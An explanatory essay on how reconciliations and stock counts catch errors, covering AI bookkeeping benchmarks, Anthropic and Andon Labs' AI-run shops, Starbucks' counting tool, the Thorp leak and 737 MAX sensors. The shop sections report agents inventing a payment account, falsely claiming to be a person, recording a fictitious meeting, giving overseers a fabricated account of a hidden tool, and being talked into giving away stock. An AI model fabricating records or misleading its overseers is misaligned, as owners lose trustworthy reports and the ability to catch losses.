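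Both records came from inside the firm and lacked the $23,500, so comparing them could not reveal the error. A bank statement wouldn't have helped either, since the firm really had paid the lawyers. The evidence was in the lawyers' bills and the agreement with the client. In another task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations after accepting a program director's internal report as the written permission it needed from the donor.

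The data company Mercor built the benchmark with the finance-software company Ramp, and it originally had 160 month-end tasks. In July 2026 Fable 5 led nine models, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists higher scores, 71.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 70.4% for Fable 5.2, but on a set of 100 tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books, because even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

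These scores probably understate how well agents do routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest companies from a larger pool on which models had scored well. They also removed 24 tasks where the agent should have refused or asked for clarification. Those tasks would have told us the most about forced matches, because they test whether an agent will leave a difference open when it lacks the information to explain it.

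### Reconciliation agents in use

The best results from real firms come from accountants who use AI, with a person still responsible for the books. In a Stanford–MIT study reported by Public Accountant, users of AI bookkeeping tools finished their month-end accounts 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, and quality did not fall. These gains are large, but they don't show how the software would do if nobody reviewed its matches.

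Vendors' own tests often measure a narrower skill, such as assigning transactions to the right category. Digits, which sells AI accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on this task, using 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None reached 70% accuracy, and Digits' own system scored higher. The test dates from 2025, so current models may do better. Categorizing differs from reconciling because a payment in the wrong category still leaves the cash balance correct.

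Large companies may soon have agents at several points in the three-way match. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a simulation, run at the software company SAP, of a business with up to 200 specialist agents. Some of the agents resolve differences between goods receipts and invoices, and others review ledger balances. The simulation tested whether a coordinating system called the right agents, and Dhanyamraju and colleagues say it doesn't establish readiness for real use. The main measure of answers rewarded expected facts but didn't penalise invented ones, so an answer that gave both a true and a false cause for a ten-unit shortage could still get full marks.

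Anthropic's user guide *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* describes how Cowork, the company's agent for office work, compares bank exports with ledger files and flags discrepancies. The user can ask for a report, journal entries to correct the discrepancies, or both. If the user asks only for a report, a person investigates the $2,500 difference. If the agent also drafts the correction, the business can keep the duties separate by having someone else check the bank's notice of the bounced cheque and then post the entry.

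## AI-run shops and the count of stock

Shops count their goods as well as their cash because a bank statement can reveal a missing $2,500 but not a missing case of drinks. Since 2025, AI agents have run a few real shops, and most of their mistakes left traces in ordinary business records such as till receipts and suppliers' invoices. Starbucks had an AI system count its stock, but withdrew the system less than eight months after it reached all of the company-run cafés in North America.

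### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran it. According to its instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and had room for about 30 of each product.

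The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler. The agent kept notes on the shop's balance and expected cash flow because the full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that for a time the agent told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had invented. The message would have looked the same with a real account number, but comparing checkout sales with the shop's actual Venmo statement would have revealed the missing payments. The agent also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Comparing the supplier's invoice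 with the till would have revealed the loss after the first sale.

Other failures, such as missed sales, did not show up in the accounts. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The agent's own notes were also unreliable. After claiming to be a person in a blue blazer, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

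### Controls in the second phase

Later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

Three of the changes concerned records. The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, so the agent could compare a price with the cost before agreeing to a sale. It could also send payment links and collect a customer's money before ordering, instead of relying on a promise to pay. Before quoting on a new product, it had to look up prices and delivery times, which made its quotes higher, its waiting times longer and both more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. The agent still could not pay suppliers itself, a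 safeguard kept from the first phase, so a person had to approve every purchase.

We can't tell from the results how much each control contributed, because the models improved at the same time and Anthropic's staff grew tired of haggling. The controls also had gaps. Humans had to approve payments to suppliers, but an agent can give away goods it already owns without making such a payment. *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the set-ups from both phases and talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

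### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and decided requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and credits cost the shop at least as much as discounts, so anyone who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement that did not show up in the shop's takings.

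Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, as two sensors of the same make may. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also reported to Cash over Slack, so Cash was often judging an account written by the agent it supervised.

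Cash wasn't reliable even at arithmetic. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and calculated the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, and credits the clear division of roles for that success.

Andon Labs had the same problem monitoring its agents. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of over $14,000 and no meaningful profit from any agent. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI overseers that read short stretches of the agents' messages and often could not tell whether an agent was being truthful. One agent, running on GPT-5, said it had a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When an employee doubted this, the agent said the tool ran on a separate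 server, out of the employee's view, and listed its inputs. An overseer reading the chat would have found this account detailed and consistent, but the employee knew which tools Andon Labs had given the agent.

Even a bank balance can mislead when it is the only record. One of the agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and described the payment as a "major cash injection". The bank balance would have risen by $1,000, but the loss would have shown up only in a list of what the shop owed its customers.

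### The San Francisco shop

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than the agent did. He told Fortune that agents did best in simple businesses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs had already moved on to harder businesses.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and people handled the physical work. That month the founders told Good Morning America that the agent had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales, while rent was about $7,500 a month. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) identifies candles as one of the items Luna had overbought.

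By September, monitors in the shop showed that $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. This is hard to reconcile with the shop's other figures. Five months' rent and the initial stock add up to $52,500 ($37,500 of it rent), yet the balance had fallen by only $40,000. Sales of $12,500 would explain the difference, but that leaves out wages for the shop's two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employed. Andon Labs may well have paid some of the costs from another account. Visitors can't tell from the monitors, and checking would require the shop's bank statements and Andon Labs' payroll.

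Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise, or for its opening day, according to RetailWire. A staff time clock with no entries for that day would reveal the mistake and settle the date. Later in the year, a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) explains that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Evidence of the lateness was available, but nobody had compared it with the policy. The agent issued warnings and arranged training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

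Luna could also be wrong about what was on its shelves. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why a certain tea suited the shop's brand, then emailed minutes later to say that the shop sold no tea. It also listed tea among its products in an interview with Sherwood News. The stock may have changed between the two interviews, and checking the shelf or a supplier's invoice would show whether it had.

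### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs used Google's Gemini instead of Claude for its next agent, Mona, which has managed a café in Stockholm since it opened on 18 April (Business Today, 2026). Baristas make the coffee, and the agent handles hiring, permits and orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises Andon Labs' post of 4 May, reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, for the first two weeks. In that period the agent sold a startup the right to name a pastry for $317. It also received $952 from a customer for 300 free-coffee codes, and the café still had to make those coffees. If the revenue includes both deals, they account for 27% of it.

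Later in May, the Associated Press reported that the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, with much of the spending on one-time set-up costs. By November, sales had slowed to fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

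The agent's orders were erratic from the start. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, which led to expensive emergency deliveries, and on some days the baristas had no bread for sandwiches. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees alone. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, telling the Associated Press that the agent forgets past orders once they drop out of it.

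A stock count would not have prevented the duplicates, because it leaves out goods on the way. Suppose a café uses ten packs of cups a week and has five in stock and twenty on order. An agent that sees an accurate count of five but has forgotten the order will buy another twenty. It also needs a list of open orders, preferably from the supplier. The same list would catch the reverse mistake, which an Andon Labs agent made while buying supplies for a Fortune conference. According to Lichtenberg, dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed the agent. It lost track of several orders, noted items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before.

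| Failure | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Invented Venmo account | Checkout sales against payments received |
| Tungsten cubes priced below cost | Supplier's invoice against the till |
| Duplicate or missing orders | Supplier's list of open orders |
| Late bread order | Time of the order, and no delivery note that morning |
| Nobody scheduled to work | Staff clock |
| Tea that the shop may not sell | Shelf count |
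| 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove | None of the usual ones |
| Sketch of a street the agent had never seen | None |

The eggs would pass the three-way match used in bookkeeping, because the order, delivery and invoice would all show 120, but the café could not cook them. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, in which the agent proposed using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf visible to customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame". Later stock counts would also reveal the mistake, though more slowly, by showing that the number of cans never fell.

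The agent sketched the pavement for an outdoor seating permit without having seen it, and the police sent the application back. Till records, invoices and stock counts don't describe a street, so somebody had to compare the sketch with the pavement itself. The agent could have asked a barista to photograph the pavement before it applied.

### Counting stock

An employee told Claudius that people were taking items from its fridge without paying. The agent proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment and offered the employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer, whereas a shopkeeper would normally start by counting the stock in the fridge.

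The *recorded balance* is the quantity that should be there:

recorded balance = last count + deliveries − sales − recorded waste.

Suppose a shop counted 24 cans on Monday and has since recorded 36 delivered, 41 sold and one thrown away damaged. Its recorded balance is 18. If a *physical count* finds 15, the three missing cans are *shrinkage*, the trade's word for stock that is missing compared with the record. A thief may have taken them. The supplier may also have delivered only 33 cans, or customers at a self-checkout may have tapped the wrong flavour, in which case the shop will have three more cans of another product than its record shows. The count shows how many cans are missing, but not who, if anyone, took them or when.

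Closing a shop to count everything is expensive, so many businesses use *cycle counts*, in which staff count a few products each day and work through the whole range over time. They usually count costly or fast-selling products more often. Regular counting also helps staff find the cause of a discrepancy, because one from last week is easier to trace than one from last year.

In a *blind count*, the person counting doesn't see the recorded balance, because someone who expects 18 cans and finds 15 may assume there are three more at the back and write down 18. If the count differs from the recorded balance, a second person can recount before anyone changes the record.

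Once the shop accepts the count of 15, it corrects the recorded balance from 18 to 15. As with the dock scale's records, an agent that can edit the counts could hide the shrinkage at this step by entering 18 instead.

Wrong stock records were common long before AI agents managed stock. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of a large US retailer with physical counts and found that 65% were wrong. Kang and Gershwin (2005), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, studied another retailer, where an average of 51% of a store's records matched the stock on the shelf exactly and 76% were within five units. An error of one unit rarely matters, but an error of six or more can easily equal a product's entire stock on the shelf.

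Errors of that size can also sustain themselves. If the record shows four cans and the shelf is empty, an automatic ordering system won't order more. With no cans to sell, no sale can lower the recorded count, and the shelf may stay empty until someone checks it. An agent that relies on the record will make the same mistake, however well it plans. Few shops have perfect records, so the agents at Andon Labs shouldn't be judged against that standard.

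### Starbucks' counting tool

Starbucks tried to improve its stock records by counting with a camera. Baristas pointed an iPad at the shelves, and software from NomadGo, a startup with 30 employees, identified and counted the products. By the end of September 2025, Starbucks had put the tool, called Automated Counting, into all 11,300 North American cafés that it ran itself. The software had achieved 99% accuracy in controlled tests and was advertised at launch as up to eight times faster than counting by hand. The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot* summarises a Fast Company investigation into what happened after the rollout, based on interviews with dozens of Starbucks employees and with NomadGo.

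When a shift supervisor near Seattle aimed an iPad at a steel fridge, the camera picked up the reflection and the counting tool counted five cartons of oat milk as ten. Elsewhere, the tool confused types of milk, mixed up syrups and, in one photograph, counted a bin as food.

At a café in Graham, Texas, patchy Wi-Fi erased a manager's stock count partway through. Her superiors had already ruled hand counts unacceptable, so the café had no usable number. Without hand counts, it had lost both its fallback and a possible check on the new method.

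Reuters reported miscounts in February 2026. Starbucks responded that the tool had improved product availability. How much this proves depends on how the company measured availability. If it used the tool's own counts, a café with an empty shelf and a misidentified syrup could appear well stocked. A better measure would be how often baristas had to turn down an order because an ingredient had run out.

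On 3 April, Starbucks told NomadGo that it was scrapping the tool. Baristas learned of the decision on 18 May from a memo that told them to remove the tracking codes from the shelves and go back to counting by hand. The company said, "When it fell short, we listened to feedback and changed course." People who worked on the programme estimated that it may have cost more than $10 million over several years.

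David Greschler, NomadGo's chief executive, called the decision a complete surprise and attributed it to a change of leadership and strategy. The Starbucks chief technology officer who had praised the tool at its launch had resigned in September, the month the rollout finished. Greschler also said that computer vision struggles with stock that keeps changing. His developers sometimes learned of new items only when they reached the shelves, and new seasonal cups and packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, so a promotion might be nearly over before the software recognised its cup. Others who worked on the tool blamed a Starbucks computer system from the 1990s that made it hard to move data from the cafés in real time.

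These explanations can all be true. A change of leadership may explain the timing, but it doesn't make a count of ten correct when there are five cartons. A test on familiar packaging is also little evidence of how the software will handle a cup that is new to it.

### When the count is also an AI's report

Employees' accounts don't establish how often the tool was wrong, and it may have been more accurate on average than tired baristas counting by hand. If it had been 99% accurate in the cafés, and if that meant it counted 99 in 100 products correctly, its counts would have been far more accurate than the stock records that DeHoratius and Raman examined. Replacing the hand count was a reasonable aim, but it was a mistake to discourage hand counts before anyone could know how the tool performed in steel fridges and with new cups.

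A second scan of the same fridge from the same angle, even with another iPad, will probably count five cartons as ten again. Delivery and sales records provide a partial check, but only if the starting count didn't come from the camera. If a café had seven cartons yesterday and has received none since, it can't have ten today. But if the camera also counted yesterday's seven cartons as fourteen, ten looks plausible. The only clue is then that the record fell by four cartons when the café sold enough drinks to use up two, and spilled or spoiled milk could explain the difference.

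Starbucks could have kept such a number and still saved most of the time. If every café had counted five randomly chosen products by hand each week, without looking at the tool's result, the company would have had 56,500 comparisons a week. If the hand counts were accurate and the tool was right 99% of the time, the two would have differed in about 565 of them. If they had differed in several thousand, Starbucks would have known within a week that the controlled tests did not represent the cafés. Sorting the differences by product and type of fridge would have pointed to the reflections and the new cups. Baristas make mistakes too, so a second person would have had to recount the products where the two counts differed. The manager in Graham would also have had a method she was allowed to use when the Wi-Fi failed.

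## Missing nuclear material and the leak at the Thorp plant

A plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel records how much nuclear material it holds and checks that record against a physical count. But much of the material is radioactive liquid in rooms that nobody can enter, so the count relies on weights and laboratory samples, and it never matches the record exactly. Nuclear accountants therefore work out in advance how large a loss they could miss. In 2005 their figures revealed a leak at the Thorp plant in north-west England, months after other instruments had picked up signs of it.

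### The material balance

Under international safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries aren't diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Operators divide each plant into areas and draw up a balance for each one. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the IAEA's equation, which in words is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

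The first three terms give the recorded balance and the last is the physical count, so the result is the difference between the two. It should be zero in an area that handles only whole items, such as intact fuel assemblies. In an area that handles liquids or powders, some difference is normal because of measurement error.

Spent fuel is typically about 1% plutonium, according to Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Its balance for one year might look like this (the figures are invented):

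| Term | Plutonium | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 5 kg |
| Receipts | 8,000 kg | 56 kg |
| Shipments | 7,900 kg | 55 kg |
| Closing stock | 560 kg | 6 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 40 kg | about 80 kg |

If the four errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the combined standard error is √(5² + 56² + 55² + 6²) ≈ 79 kg, or about 1% of the year's receipts. The missing 40 kg is about half of that, so it is no evidence of a loss. But 40 kg is five times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

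Measurement errors are often related, and related errors can cancel or add up. If one scale weighs both receipts and shipments and reads 0.7% high, the two errors nearly cancel. If the plant uses that scale only for receipts, about 56 kg will seem to disappear every year.

### The smallest detectable loss

Suppose the plant accepts a false alarm in 5% of the years in which nothing is missing. With a standard error of 80 kg, it must set its tolerance at 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. It would then catch a loss of exactly 132 kg only half the time, because random error is as likely to push the result below the tolerance as above it. To catch a loss 95% of the time, the plant needs the loss to exceed the tolerance by another 1.65 standard errors:

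(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

If a thief took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

Anyone who knows the standard error can do this calculation before the plant opens, and it also applies outside the nuclear industry. If an AI agent runs a fuel depot that handles 8,000 tonnes a year and the yearly balance has a 1% standard error, the owner can't rely on that balance to reveal a loss of less than 264 tonnes, so a careless agent could pass the check.

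### Shorter periods, better instruments, seals and cameras

Halving the standard error halves the smallest detectable loss, to 132 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg in a yearly balance, the plant would need a standard error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput, compared with 1% in the example.

More frequent balances help more, because less material passes through the plant between them. But the plant then has to measure the stock in its tanks each time, and that error doesn't shrink with the period. The last column below assumes 500 kg of stock, measured to 1% at the start and end of each period:

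| Time between balances | Smallest detectable loss, errors in flows only | Including errors in stock |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 264 kg | 265 kg |
| One month | 22 kg | 32 kg |
| 11 days | 8 kg | 25 kg |

These figures are for a loss within a single period. A thief could take 5 kg a month, or 60 kg a year, and stay well below the monthly limit. If the monthly errors are unrelated, adding the months together lowers the smallest detectable loss for the whole year to about 76 kg, ignoring errors in stock. If every month's error comes from the same badly calibrated instrument, the plant gains nothing over a yearly balance. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, also give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the plant has to widen its tolerance or investigate more often.

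Seals and cameras cover some of what measurement misses. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes containment, such as sealing a container, and surveillance, such as filming it, as complements to measurement. An intact seal lets inspectors keep using a container's earlier weight, so the container adds no new error. A camera may record someone carrying out 8 kg that the balance would never reveal. Seals and cameras don't measure how much is missing, but they don't share the scale's errors, so a dishonest insider would have to get past several checks that fail for different reasons.

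### A pipe breaks at Thorp

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, or Thorp, at Sellafield dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. Before separating them, the plant collected the solution in one of two 23 m³ accountancy tanks, where operators stirred, sampled and weighed it. Each tank hung on steel rods from scales outside the radiation shielding.

One of the pipes feeding these tanks broke from metal fatigue. According to *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), written by staff of the operator and its American sister company, the designers had planned blocks to stop the tanks from swaying. The blocks were removed late in the project because they might have transmitted too much force to the walls in an earthquake. That seemed safe as long as operators stirred only full tanks, for three hours at a time. From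 1996, however, operators stirred for longer, and stirred partly filled tanks, to find out whether this would make the uranium and plutonium measurements used in the balance more accurate. The tanks swayed more, which helped to crack the pipe and cause the loss that the balance later revealed.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then Britain's nuclear safety regulator, investigated the leak and published a report in 2007. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* summarises the report, which puts the leak at about 83 m³ of liquor containing some 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including about 160 kg of plutonium. The operator calculated that 19 tonnes of uranium had leaked in about 85 m³. Liquor at this stage usually held 250 g of uranium per litre, or about 21 tonnes in 83 m³, so the two estimates are reasonably close. The Guardian reported early on that enough liquid had leaked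 to half-fill an Olympic swimming pool, which was about 15 times too high.

HSE concluded that the leak began before 28 August 2004, and the operator's board of inquiry thought it might have started in July. A camera showed the leaked liquor on 20 April 2005, so the leak had gone unnoticed for about eight or nine months. All the liquor stayed inside the steel-lined room, known as a cell, and the operator had recovered it by mid-June. Nobody was hurt.

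### What the instruments had picked up

Thorp's accountants compared two estimates of the material in each campaign, a run of fuel usually from one customer. The first came from the reactor's records of how long the fuel had been in use, and the second from weighing and sampling the dissolved fuel. Thorp normally expected the gap between them, called the *shipper-receiver difference*, to be within 0.45% either way. The plant also had a level gauge and laboratory samples from two sumps, the low points in the cell floor where leaked liquid collects. The dates come from HSE's findings and from Nuclear Engineering International's account of the operator's inquiry.

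| Date | Sign of a leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | First campaign's difference is 0.59% | Staff do not consider it significant |
| 28 August | Sample from one sump contains 50 g of uranium per litre | Laboratory faxes the result, and nobody enters it until April |
| 26 November | Sample from the other sump contains 9 g per litre | None recorded |
| 15 January 2005 | Sump level jumps by 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | None recorded |
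| 24 February | Second sump now contains 60 g per litre | None recorded |
| 17 March | Second campaign's difference is 3% | A recheck confirms it, but staff suspect a calculation error |
| 13–14 April | Final differences for the first and third campaigns are 3.9% and 9% | Managers trace the sump samples and ask for a camera inspection |

The 3.9% is given as the final figure for the first campaign, but it may belong to the second, whose first figure was 3%. The first campaign lasted three weeks, and its figure in August was 0.59%. At Thorp's usual 3 to 5 tonnes of fuel a day, 3.9% would be a loss of about 2.5 to 4 tonnes, or 10 to 16 m³ of liquor, by early August 2004. But HSE's investigation found that the leak was probably small until January 2005, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*.

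The sump samples should have revealed a much smaller leak than the balance could. The accountants could easily have missed a leak of 0.45%, which in a campaign of 100 tonnes is 450 kg of uranium, or 1.8 m³ of liquor. The sumps normally held only a few litres of dilute acid and no uranium. The board of inquiry considered the uranium concentrations in the samples impossible without a significant leak.

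However, many samples never reached the laboratory. Since July 2003, nine attempts to sample the sump under the tanks had produced an empty pot, and staff had tried again after only two of them. Five of the nine failed attempts happened while the pipe was leaking. Burrows and colleagues write that most of the automatic samples contained no uranium or plutonium, but an empty pot would contain none even if the sump were full. At some point the plant had also reduced routine sampling from monthly to every three months, and HSE couldn't establish why.

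The level gauge in the same sump was worse. It worked by blowing air into the liquid and measuring the pressure, and it needed a little acid in the sump at all times. Staff found it hard to keep the right depth, so the gauge had been in a "low" alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, according to Livens and Bodel. The plant's safety case, which set out why it was safe to run, attached importance only to a "high" alarm. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) counts over 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, of which operators investigated two.

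When the camera found the liquor, the gauge still read normal. After a remote reset, its reading jumped from 0.2 m to 1.8 m and then drifted down again. The Department of Energy attributes the false readings to a low air flow, probably left over from earlier maintenance. Burrows and colleagues also mention a faulty pressure sensor, while Livens and Bodel blame a stuck float. Routine maintenance tested parts of the gauge but never checked whether the whole instrument responded to rising liquid.

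The control system also recorded how much liquor left one tank and how much arrived in the next. The difference between the two amounts grew as the leak did, but operators didn't routinely look at these records, and many had no training in the software that displayed them. Burrows and colleagues think the difference would have become noticeable only once the leak was large.

### Why staff did not act sooner

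The board of inquiry found that everyone it interviewed had considered a leak of this size inconceivable. Thorp was Sellafield's newest and best-built reprocessing plant, with welded steel pipes throughout, so people assumed that a large discrepancy had to be a paperwork error. Yet a pipe in another cell had leaked for years before staff found it in 1998, despite similar warning signs in sump levels and samples. An internal investigation made 28 recommendations, mostly about sumps and their instruments, but the company kept no formal record of which it had carried out.

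Even without this overconfidence, important information was easy to miss. New alarms pushed older ones down the screen, and operators also saw alarms from parts of the plant they didn't run. Burrows and colleagues say staff overlooked the positive samples mainly because they had so much other information to deal with. An AI agent could help by reading every electronic result as it arrived, but it couldn't read a fax that existed only on paper.

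The accountants had better reasons for doubt. Their calculations were complex, and on 22 March the preliminary figures for the third campaign suggested no significant loss. They concluded that the 3% was probably an error confined to the second campaign. The preliminary figures turned out to be badly misleading, as the final figure for the third campaign was 9%. A calculation error was also a weak explanation for the 3%, because nobody had found one and an independent check had confirmed the figure.

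### How well did the accounting work?

The accounting finally led people to the leak. It succeeded because it didn't depend on the sump instruments, so a faulty gauge couldn't change the weight of a tank or the reactor's fuel records. The IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, also had inspectors permanently at Thorp, with their own instruments and sampling arrangements.

The system also did better than a simple yearly balance would have. The leaked liquor contained 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. In the plant with the 80 kg standard error, a yearly balance would trigger an alarm for a loss that large only about 64% of the time. Thorp took a physical inventory at least every six months and usually after each campaign, and its tolerance was narrower. By the third campaign, the difference was 20 times that tolerance.

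Accepting the 0.59% difference in August was not careless either. If the 0.45% tolerance was meant to cover 95% of ordinary results, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.59% or more about once in a hundred campaigns. Shutting a plant over every such result would be expensive. The board called the figure a possible early sign only in hindsight.

Leak detection wasn't the accountants' job, which is the strongest point in their favour. Livens and Bodel note that Thorp kept these accounts to meet international commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the figures could take over a month to produce after a campaign ended. The safety case relied on other equipment to detect a leak within a few days. When the judge fined the operator £500,000 in October 2006, he said it should have found the leak "probably within days", according to Nuclear Monitor (2006). That criticism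 applies mainly to the gauge and the samples, and to the people responsible for them.

Most of the liquor had probably escaped before the accountants had their first clear warning. The second campaign ended on 29 January, but its 3% figure arrived 47 days later, on 17 March. By then the third campaign had been over for almost three weeks. The operator attributed all 19 tonnes of missing uranium to these three campaigns, though the pressure group CORE suspected that runs of British fuel had lost material too. If staff had responded to the sample of 28 August, they could have prevented most of the spill.

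Critics also faulted how the plant handled the figures afterwards. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), a review by the consulting engineer John Large, argues that the safeguards department failed to get its message through to management. It adds that staff sometimes completed the accounts months after a batch had passed through the whole plant. The board of inquiry similarly found that operational managers did not know about the accountants' growing concern until three consecutive campaigns had shown high differences.

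In February 2006 the European Commission formally warned the operator about its accounting and reporting procedures at Sellafield, including Thorp. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) concerns whether the procedures were adequate and states that it doesn't find that any material was lost or diverted, so it is weaker evidence against the balance than it may seem.

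Greater precision would have helped in August, when the difference was barely outside the tolerance. It would have helped little in March, when the difference was 3%, already nearly seven times the tolerance. At that point somebody needed to be responsible for checking the cell by a fixed date, whether or not they believed the figure. That person could have started with the sump results from November and February, which were already on file. Managers traced those results only after the final figures arrived in mid-April.

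On Friday 15 April, the plant received a request for a camera inspection that weekend, which was to take priority over production. The operations managers didn't know the reason for the request, thought the inspection was too much work for the shift team and put it off until Monday. The shutdown and inspection began on Tuesday 19 April, 33 days after the 3% figure.

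## Aircraft that trusted the wrong sensor

Managers at Thorp had weeks to think about a discrepancy before they looked for a leak, but flight-control software may act on a sensor reading within seconds. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which readings the software compares and what it does when they differ. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. It did not use a second sensor on the other side of the aircraft. An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after two of its three sensors froze at almost the same value.

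### What the sensor measures

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. As an aircraft slows, it needs a larger angle to produce the same lift. Beyond a critical angle the wing stalls, meaning it abruptly loses lift.

The sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that lines up with the airflow like a weathervane, and an encoder turns its position into an electrical signal. Because the fuselage disturbs the nearby air, a computer has to correct this local reading to get the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Software uses the result to warn pilots of a stall and, on some aircraft, to move the control surfaces automatically.

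### Two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It could turn the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which took about nine seconds.

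The original MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software, and five seconds later it issued another command if the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

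On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after the plane had shown speed and altitude faults. The replacement had a 21° error from an earlier repair. The final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found that the installation test had not revealed the error. The test would have revealed it if the mechanics had followed the manual, but the investigators couldn't establish whether they had.

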